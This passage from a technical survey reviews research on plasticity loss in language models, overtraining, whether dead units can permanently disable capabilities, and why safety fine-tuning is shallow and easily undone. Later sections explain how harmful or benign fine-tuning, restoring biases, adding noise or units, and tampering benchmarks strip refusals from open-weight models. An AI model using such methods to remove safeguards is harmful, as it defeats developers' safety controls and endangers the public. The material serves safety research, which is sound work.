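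For a model with seven billion parameters, the law gives about 9 trillion tokens. This prediction is much weaker because the model is 22 times the size of the largest one tested.

### No single internal measure explains it

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked inside the models for the usual signs of lost plasticity. Dormant units became more common in some models and were concentrated in particular layers. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth of nine layers were dormant at a threshold of 0.01. In the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% were dormant in the tenth of 11 layers. But the 12-million-parameter model, which had some of the worst plasticity loss, kept declining after the fifth cycle without any further rise in dormant units.

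Weight size was no better a guide. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew during the first seven cycles while its Vietnamese score was still improving. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for 12 cycles after its score started to decline.

The researchers also examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. If a head gives token i a share p_i of its attention, its entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. They called a head *collapsed* if its average entropy was below 10% of the maximum, roughly the entropy of attention split equally between two tokens, and *lazy* if it was above 90%, roughly that of an equal split among 500. Whole layers became collapsed or lazy, but at different times in different models. One collapsed layer later recovered during ordinary training, so even a layer-wide change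 is not necessarily permanent.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a different drawback of long pretraining. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, because its developers had published copies saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

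Before fine-tuning, the copies kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge. It did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. They did not find it in seven-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

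The learning rate fell during pretraining, which confounded comparisons between the published checkpoints. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The same noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. They call this growing vulnerability *progressive sensitivity*.

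Overtraining becomes catastrophic when this extra damage exceeds the benefit of more pretraining. Springer and colleagues prove that this can happen in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the nth feature has strength σ_n, learning it changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose d = 100 and γ = 0.05, so 2dγ² = 0.5. A feature of strength 2 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss without noise by 0.04 but raises the noisy loss by at least 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain, and each makes the network slightly better but less robust.

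A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can limit the damage, but the model may then learn the new task poorly. In the small models, choosing the rate that worked best on the new task did not always prevent the damage. For example, models with very long pretraining still became worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on mathematics or code.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining could make fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems less stable, so that a small disturbance during fine-tuning was more likely to produce a substantially different model.

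### Fragility is not an inability to learn

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss, and their estimate of 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters is close to the point where OLMo-1B began to decline. But the Vietnamese test measured only how well a model learned new data, whereas much of OLMo-1B's decline was in capabilities it already had. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on the new task, even as the model lost more of its other capabilities.

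The distinction is not clear-cut. The lower AlpacaEval score was on the task that fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and the small models also learned two of the classification tasks less well after very long pretraining. But following instructions well also depends on general knowledge, so damage to old capabilities could explain at least part of the AlpacaEval result.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that overtrained models learn new features and forget old ones more readily. They attribute this to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the weights are at a minimum of the old task's loss, moving them a distance δ in a direction with curvature h raises that loss by about ½hδ². A step of 0.1 therefore raises it by 0.5 when h = 100 and by 2 when h = 400.

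Sharpness depends partly on the learning rate. With plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to the stability limit of about 2/η and then stay near it. Lowering the rate towards the end of pretraining, as most developers do, raises this limit. Rofin and colleagues found this pattern in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and then reduced it. Estimated sharpness stayed flat until the reduction and then rose steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

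The timing is strong evidence, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. The learning rate at the end of pretraining cannot fully explain the sensitivity, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and still found more sensitivity after longer training. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the two accounts may be compatible. Learning-rate decay cannot explain the Vietnamese results, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up for each language, which is another reason to treat the two problems separately.

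How much a fragile model forgets also depends on how developers update it. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining, but changed the training objective gradually:

(1 − α) · (pretraining loss) + α · (fine-tuning loss)

with α rising from 0 to 1 near the start of fine-tuning. With an abrupt switch, longer pretraining led to worse results, as before. With the gradual switch, performance held steady or improved, and the best result on one of the two instruction datasets came from the copy with the most pretraining. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into fine-tuning also helped. Catastrophic overtraining is therefore partly a result of the fine-tuning method and not a fixed property of the weights.

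### Weight decay during pretraining

Developers can also prepare a model for later training while they pretrain it. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of FIRE) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned each one on reasoning, language understanding and safety tasks.

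Weight decay in pretraining is usually set to 0.1. The best setting for reasoning after fine-tuning was 1.0 for models that had seen 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model that had seen 140. Stronger decay was still better when the researchers varied the learning rate in pretraining, and when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

The model with the lowest pretraining loss is therefore not always the best one to fine-tune. In the 140-token group, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. But both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on reasoning after fine-tuning.

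Han and colleagues measured plasticity by how well a model performed after fine-tuning, which also depends on what it could do beforehand. Stronger weight decay made information such as the topic of a text easier to read from the models' internal representations, so these models may have had a better starting point. The experiments also compared models at the end of pretraining, so they do not show whether weight decay slows a decline in plasticity over time. The multilingual models lost plasticity despite a weight decay of 0.1. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggested higher values as a possible remedy but did not test them. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the benefit extends to much larger models.

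### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can reduce plasticity too. Many developers use supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether too much supervised fine-tuning makes reinforcement learning less effective.

They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. They also tried to repair the 32-pass version before reinforcement learning. These are the average scores on eight tests of mathematics and other subjects:

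| Version | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The 32-pass version started slightly ahead but gained much less. It had become overconfident, putting nearly all its probability on a single next token. This is a problem because the reinforcement learning method has the model write eight answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight are the same, none scores above the average. The overtrained version also had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less.

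The repair had two steps. Liu and colleagues first averaged the overtrained weights with those of the base model, the version from before fine-tuning:

θ = 0.5 · θ_overtrained + 0.5 · θ_base

They then found the neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions and reset them to their base values. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, the same as the 2-pass version, and the reset added another 0.5. The gain of 12.1 overstates the benefit because the repair first reduced the model's score to 5.4. The final scores are a better comparison and show that the repair restored the model's ability to benefit from reinforcement learning.

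The same pattern appeared when they trained Qwen3-8B to use tools in simulated customer service, but the differences were small. The final averages were 53.8 after moderate fine-tuning, 52.5 after excessive fine-tuning and 53.9 after the repair.

Outside intervention could reverse this loss, but the repair partly undid the fine-tuning and required a copy of the base model. Liu and colleagues leave repair without that copy to future work. The experiment doesn't show whether the overtrained model would have caught up with more reinforcement learning.

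### Could lost plasticity make a model harder to correct?

Developers sometimes discover a fault in a model only after it is in use. For example, the model might help with a new kind of cyberattack. If long training has reduced the model's plasticity, correcting the fault might take more data or more training.

The direct evidence for this argument is that small language models learn an unfamiliar language slightly less efficiently after very long training. That much larger models reach the same point is an extrapolation, and that they would also be slower to learn safe behaviour is an inference. Even if both are true, a slowdown of a few percent would hardly matter, because if a correction normally takes 1,000 fine-tuning steps, a developer can easily run 1,050.

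To test safety training, Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored how harmful the models' responses were to 100 malicious requests. They report that stronger weight decay in pretraining improved results on this task as well as the others. This is direct evidence that choices in pretraining can affect how well safety training works. But the experiment varied weight decay, not the length of training, so it does not show that plasticity lost over time makes a model harder to correct.

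Excessive fine-tuning is a more plausible obstacle, because its effect on later learning was much larger. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time. Eight sampled answers then have about a 57% chance of including at least one refusal, so reinforcement learning often has a good answer to reward. If overconfidence reduces the refusal rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 0.8%. Applying the mathematics result to safety is an inference, since Liu and colleagues did not try to correct harmful behaviour. Developers could avoid the sampling problem by fine-tuning directly on examples of refusals.

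Fragility creates the opposite risk, that a model learns safe behaviour but loses it in a routine update, such as fine-tuning on customer service conversations. Springer and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make models forget more of their general capabilities during fine-tuning. They measured general knowledge and reasoning, not refusals, so it is an inference that models would also forget more of their safety training. Safety training also comes after pretraining, so a model may store what it learned there differently. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but that alone does not show that longer pretraining makes the problem worse.

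The two risks also call for different precautions. A low learning rate protects a fragile model's existing behaviour but slows any correction. If Rofin and colleagues are right that overtrained models change more with each step, such models might be easier to correct but also more likely to lose the correction later. Researchers could test this directly by taking copies from several stages of one pretraining run, giving each the same safety fine-tuning and recording how many steps it needed. They would then give each copy the same harmless update and measure how many of its refusals survived.

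## Whether dead units could permanently disable a capability

Developers usually want to avoid leaving units unable to learn, but one might try to do it on purpose. If the units behind a dangerous skill were stuck for good, the developer could release the model without worrying that someone would retrain it to do harm. The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. Training can put units into a state that gradient descent does not leave.
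2. A developer can make a capability depend wholly on such units.
3. No other part of the network can take over their function.
4. Anyone who trains the model later uses only gradient descent, starting from the released weights.

If all four are true, the capability stays disabled. The first is true in some cases, because Joudaki and colleagues' theorem on frozen units holds as long as a unit's slope is zero on every input it receives. The other three are harder to satisfy.

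### Does a capability depend on a few units?

The evidence for premise 2 looks good at first. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, searched three language models for the weights that matter most for writing code. They multiplied each weight by its gradient on samples of code, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They took the top 0.5% of weights by this score, left out any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text, and set the rest to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights, of similar sizes and in the same parts of the network. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

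| Weights set to zero | Coding | Maths | Common sense | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 8.3 |
| Coding weights, 0.25% cut-off | 3.7% | 47.5% | 71.0% | 13.8 |
| Coding weights, 0.5% cut-off | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% | 15.3 |
| Control for the 0.5% cut-off | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 9.4 |

Coding performance also fell to zero in the other two models at the 0.5% cut-off. When Kum and colleagues compressed the models, zeroing the same weights still reduced coding performance to zero or close to it.

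Attention heads can be just as important. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each head contributed by switching off random groups of heads and measuring the model's scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off five of the 1,024 heads lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 41 percentage points and general performance by only one. Two of the five heads accounted for most of the drop.

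But a capability that needs certain heads can also need other parts of the model. When Bair and colleagues kept the maths heads and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly at maths. They describe such heads as necessary but not sufficient. Coding was also less concentrated in this model, where losing the top five coding heads lowered the score by only about 12 points. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes capabilities as patterns of weight changes spread across many layers and modules. If that is right, there may be no separate group of units whose death would remove a capability.

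Hazardous knowledge, which developers would most like to disable, seems especially hard to locate. Bair and colleagues tried to find the attention heads that models use to answer WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method they tried produced a large drop in WMDP accuracy. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced accuracy to chance on WMDP, but also on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They suspect that this head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. A developer who disabled it might wrongly conclude that the hazardous knowledge was gone, when the model had only become worse at answering such questions.

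All of these experiments tested the damaged models without retraining them. They show which components a trained model relies on, but not which ones it could learn to use instead.

### When other units take over

Some networks have backup components that take over without any retraining. As GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", certain attention heads copy the name "Rebecca" to the output. If someone switches those heads off, backup heads do the copying. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on such sentences could also turn a backup head into a regular copying head. After three passes through the data, that head's contribution to the score of the correct name had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

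Retraining after a removal tests premise 3 more directly. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, this pruning lowered the labelling score (F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.937 to 0.034. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

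The concept returned in different parts of the network. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names. After retraining, the layer two steps earlier had the largest share. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One that used to respond to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. Lo and colleagues warn that this link between a neuron's old and new responses is only a tendency.

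This is strong evidence against premise 3 for a simple skill, because half of the network was enough to perform it. The original fine-tuning took only three passes through the data, so a recovery in two may be little faster than learning the task for the first time, and it isn't evidence that the pruned model retained any of the task. Lo and colleagues did not compare the pruned model with a never-trained control. Pruning the place-name neurons had less effect on another model, DistilGPT2, whose score fell only from 0.434 to 0.385. Pruning the same number of neurons at random did more damage, which took longer to repair.

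If the original components are still there, retraining may repair them. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that ended with the wrong name, which stopped the copying heads from working properly. A few passes through correct sentences then restored the original mechanisms. If a developer only disrupts the components a capability normally uses, later training will therefore probably restore them.

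The best support for premise 3 comes from networks that have lost a lot of capacity. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) physically removed neurons from models specialised in maths or coding, starting with those least specific to the task. Removing 35% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of a seven-billion-parameter maths model cut its accuracy from 94% to 58%, and two passes of fine-tuning raised it only to 74%. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model fell from 63% to 7%, then recovered to 31% with fine-tuning. *PASER* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning pruned language models on a full set of recovery data rarely gave satisfactory results.

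These losses might shrink with more training. Siam and colleagues suggest that their narrow fine-tuning data limited the recovery, and they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In the opposite experiment, they removed the neurons most specific to the task. Removing about 10% of them completely destroyed performance on that task, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed fairly stable. This is much closer to evidence that dead units could permanently disable a capability, but they did not retrain those models.

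Premise 3 holds only if the surviving units either cannot get the information they need or cannot learn what to do with it. Blocking the information is difficult in a language model because questions about nerve agents and cooking pass through the same layers, and skip connections carry each layer's input around any dead units. It would be easier if the information passed through a component used only for that capability. For example, suppose a model processes images in a separate component. If every unit in one layer of that component outputs zero and no skip connection bypasses that layer, the rest of the model receives nothing that distinguishes one image from another.

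### An example with two weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only one route, so premises 2 and 3 hold by construction. The model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x, where the input x is either 1 or −1. The task is to output x, so any weights with ab = 1 solve it.

Suppose a developer disables the task by training the model to output zero. With either (a, b) = (0, 1) or (a, b) = (0, 0), the model outputs zero for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two settings.

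Now someone tries to restore the task. With the loss ½(abx − x)², and because x² is always 1, the gradients are

∂L/∂a = (ab − 1) · b

∂L/∂b = (ab − 1) · a

At weights (0, 1), the gradients are −1 and 0, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives (1, 1) and fully restores the task. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so training never changes the weights. Different data would not help, because each gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is also zero. Rosati and colleagues use such examples to show that a model can contain no information about a task and still relearn it almost at once.

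The model at (0, 0) is stuck, as the argument requires, but almost any small change to its weights lets it recover. If both weights are changed to 0.01, the gradients are about −0.01, so the first step roughly doubles each weight, and so does the next. After seven steps, each weight is about 0.98 and the output is 0.96x. A change a hundred times smaller delays the recovery by only six or seven steps. Changing just one of the weights also works. The model fails to recover only if the change makes the weights exactly equal and opposite, which a random change almost never does.

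Gradual training also does not easily reach the trap at (0, 0). When small gradient steps push the output towards zero, a² − b² stays almost constant, so a model that starts at (1, 1.41) ends up near (0, 1), where relearning takes one step. Only weights that start equal in size approach (0, 0), and they do so more and more slowly. Starting from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 50,000 steps to bring both weights down to 0.01. Retraining at the same learning rate then brings the output back to 0.81x in about 55 steps.

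A developer could skip the training and set both weights to zero by hand, but anyone who has the model can edit the weights too.

### What a later trainer can change

Premise 4 assumes that later trainers will use only gradient descent and leave the network's structure alone. But someone who downloads a model's weights can change the model in any way, such as by adding noise, giving dead units new random weights, or inserting new units next to the old ones.

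Adding a third weight to the two-weight example makes the task recoverable, even though a and b remain stuck at zero. Suppose the output becomes a·b·x + c·x, with all three weights at zero. The model still outputs zero, but the gradient for c is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets c to 1 and restores the task.

Some ways of killing a unit even protect its learned weights. Suppose a developer disables a ReLU unit by lowering its bias from 0.5 to −1,000. The unit now outputs zero on any realistic input, but its other weights keep their earlier values, apart from any weight decay. Anyone who restores the bias gets the old unit back without any training. If they don't know the original bias, they only have to find one number per unit. To remove the knowledge, the developer would also have to erase the weights, which would work equally well whether or not the unit could still learn.

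The premise is more realistic if the developer keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. The developer then chooses the optimiser and can rule out resets, noise and added units. But training on customers' data could still restore the capability through the surviving units.

### The cost of disabling enough

To satisfy premise 3, a developer would have to disable every unit that could learn the capability, as well as those that currently perform it. The model needs most of these units for everything else it does.

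In the coding experiment, the 0.5% cut-off reduced coding to zero, but maths also fell from 81.5% to 18%, even though Kum and colleagues had tried to leave out weights that mattered for general text. The control lost only seven points in maths, so most of the damage came from the particular weights they chose. Bair and colleagues found an even more widely shared component, a single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, scores fell by 81 points in maths, 63 in coding and 38 on general tests.

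Unlearning experiments have run into the same problem. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, in 100 successive rounds. They then tried to reverse the damage by briefly training on all the data they had removed:

| Learning rate | Data | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | To forget | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
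| 0.000005 | To keep | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | To forget | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | To keep | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Both versions of the model seemed badly damaged after unlearning, but one recovered completely and the other hardly at all. The one that didn't recover lost what it was supposed to keep as well as what it was supposed to forget. Xu and colleagues attribute the lasting loss to large changes that built up across many layers, so it isn't evidence about dead units in particular. It does show that making a network hard to retrain in general is much easier than making it hard to retrain only for one purpose.

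They came closest to a lasting, targeted loss with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the data to forget fell from 79% to 28%, and brief training on unrelated text raised it only to 32%, but accuracy on the data to keep also fell, from 66% to 51%. The retraining was also deliberately weak, because it used none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, a tenth of that material was enough to restore performance.

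Disabling one capability after another may make later removals harder. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested image classifiers with a series of removal requests and found that, across different unlearning methods, unlearning worked less well than it did for a single request.

### What remains of the argument

The argument still holds for a capability that has a separate route, as long as whoever trains the model leaves it alone. Dead units might also stop a capability from returning by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes the model on its customer records and has no reason to reset anything. In both cases, dead units offer little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to restore the capability.

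How much the rest of the network can help with relearning matters most to that person. A trap in the weights reaches grade 3, but a little noise or a few new units may be enough to get past it. Grade 4 requires relearning to take as much training as learning the capability from the start, and dead units do little to ensure that. If a developer erased every unit that stored a model's chemistry, the model would keep its abilities in English, arithmetic and perhaps a good deal of biology. At best for the developer, chemistry would be as hard for the model to relearn as it is for a never-trained control with slightly fewer units to learn, and such a control can learn it.

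## What safety fine-tuning changes, and what later training brings back

Developers usually fine-tune a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and seldom try to disable its units. This works fairly well until somebody trains the model again. A model can learn to refuse a request without losing the ability to fulfil it, and most of the evidence suggests that the ability stays.

### What the training rewards

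In supervised safety fine-tuning, a developer pairs a harmful request x with a refusal y and minimises

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. If a model already gives the refusal a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001 and the gradient is close to zero. A model that never learned any chemistry can reach this point, and so can one that knows a great deal of chemistry and declines to share it. Their losses are equal, so nothing in the objective pushes the second model towards the first.

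Preference training compares two answers to the same request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ is

−log σ(β log P − β log N), where P = π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) and N = π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)

Here π_ref is the model before this training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start P and N are both 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.22. DPO directly penalises the probability of writing the harmful answer, but not the knowledge behind it.

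An easy way to lower either loss is to raise the score for refusing. Suppose a model can begin its answer by complying, with a logit of 5, or by refusing, with a logit of 2. It complies about 95% of the time. If training raises the refusal logit to 8, the model refuses about 95% of the time, although the compliance logit and everything that produces it have not changed. If later training happened to add 6 to the compliance logit, the model would again comply about 95% of the time.

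### Early evidence from small models

The first studies to look for this pattern inside fine-tuned models used small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained transformers to count how often the letter a appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so a model could keep counting a and add one. They call this kind of added step a *wrapper*. When they fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and made it worse at the new task. A higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying ability more.

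They also ran a relearning test with a never-trained control. They pretrained language models on short children's stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned them not to write twists. The control never saw a twist in pretraining. They then trained all the models to write twists. Two of the fine-tuned versions wrote twists as rarely as the control at the start, which makes them the fairest comparison:

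| Stories with a twist after | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-trained control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first version reached 56% within 30 steps, while the control was still at 44% after 300, so the ratio of recovery times at that level is below 0.1. The percentages are rough, since nearly all are close to a multiple of one-sixteenth and each may therefore come from only about 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

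In the counting experiments, models relearned to count a faster when the old ability suited the new task well, taking 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had relied on a shortcut like adding one needed about 3,000 steps, two-thirds of the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count a.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found another kind of bypass. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, lowering its average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.45 to 0.21. But the weights hardly changed. Every block of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO, where 1 means the same direction.

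Their explanation uses the structure of a transformer's feed-forward layers, whose output is

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with m_i = f(x · k_i)

Each unit i has a vector k_i that determines when it responds and a vector v_i that it adds to the output. Lee and colleagues had found units whose v_i made insults and swear words more likely. After DPO those vectors were still there, but small changes across many earlier layers had shifted the input x, which lowered the units' activations m_i. For a unit with k = (1, 0), k · x is 2 when x = (2, 1) and −0.1 when x = (−0.1, 1). The unit becomes silent because its input changed, like the silent ReLU units that a new input can reactivate. Lee and colleagues showed that reactivating these units made the model toxic again.

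Neither study used a large chat model, and toxicity is more a habit of speech than a skill. But both studies found that training models to stop doing something left their means of doing it largely intact.

### Why refusals depend on the first few words

In chat models, much of the change is in the first few words of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with a refusal phrase. With the best phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. For the base model of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85% to 1%. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect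 by supplying the opening words.

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat and base models along harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so a chat model that has begun a harmful answer has little to stop it from continuing. They attribute this to the training data. Human writers rarely produce examples that begin to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once almost never generates the later part of a harmful answer, so it never receives a penalty there.

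The loss also trains early tokens more strongly. Suppose the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, and each later token 90% once the first is in place. The first token contributes 3.0 to the loss and each later token about 0.1. The gradient on the correct token's logit is p − 1, so it is −0.95 for the first token and −0.1 for each later one. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety training to this sort of fading signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of the result for base models that tend to continue a text in the way it began. Gradient descent mainly changes such a model's predictions at early positions and leaves the later ones close to the base model's.

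Better safety training can affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. This makes refusals harder to bypass, but it may leave all of the model's earlier knowledge intact.

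Recent work also distinguishes refusing from detecting harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that an internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as the model continues writing a harmful response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) cites two other 2026 studies in which recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate processes. A model can therefore stop refusing without losing the information it would need to refuse.

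### How later training erodes refusals

If refusals depend on a small adjustment, a little training should be enough to undo them. In 2023, Qi and other colleagues reported that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could make chat models less safe. In the 2024 study, deliberately harmful fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88% within a few gradient steps.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied the harmless case in more detail. They used two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave some copies additional safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. All the copies then went through the same short round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions:

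| Model | Extra safety examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 60% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen | None | 7% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety collapsed while general ability declined only mildly. This is true of Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but Llama lost 14 to 16. Fine-tuning therefore damaged Llama more broadly, and some of its lost refusals may be part of that damage. A perfect score before fine-tuning also did not predict how well the refusals would last.

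The researchers converted Llama's state at each layer into next-token scores. The signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and finished higher, much as in the example of the two logits. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which recovered 97% of the original margin in favour of refusing. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the final layer's state feeds almost directly into the output, so copying it was bound to restore most of the difference.

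After the harmless fine-tuning, refusals became eleven times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. This increased sensitivity, or sharpness, may help explain why refusals are so much easier to disturb, but it appeared together with the damage and could be a result of it.

Developers can limit the erosion. When LoRA replaced full fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers from the Llama copy with the most safety training rose to only 11%, although longer fine-tuning brought it to 31%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that safety is better preserved when developers reduce changes to the small set of tokens that refusals rely on most. These precautions help a company that wants to keep its model safe, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

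### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test of that second case, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Some kinds were harmless fine-tuning, and others aimed to elicit harmful answers. For each model and method, they searched for the version that gave the most harmful answers while losing no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. They graded answers from 0 to 1, with higher marks for compliant, specific and convincing ones.

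Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and early tests of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so greater size did not help. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more meaningful, because without it the search could select broken models. One version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and such a model may comply with dangerous requests without being of much use. Even with the limit, the grade measures how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work.

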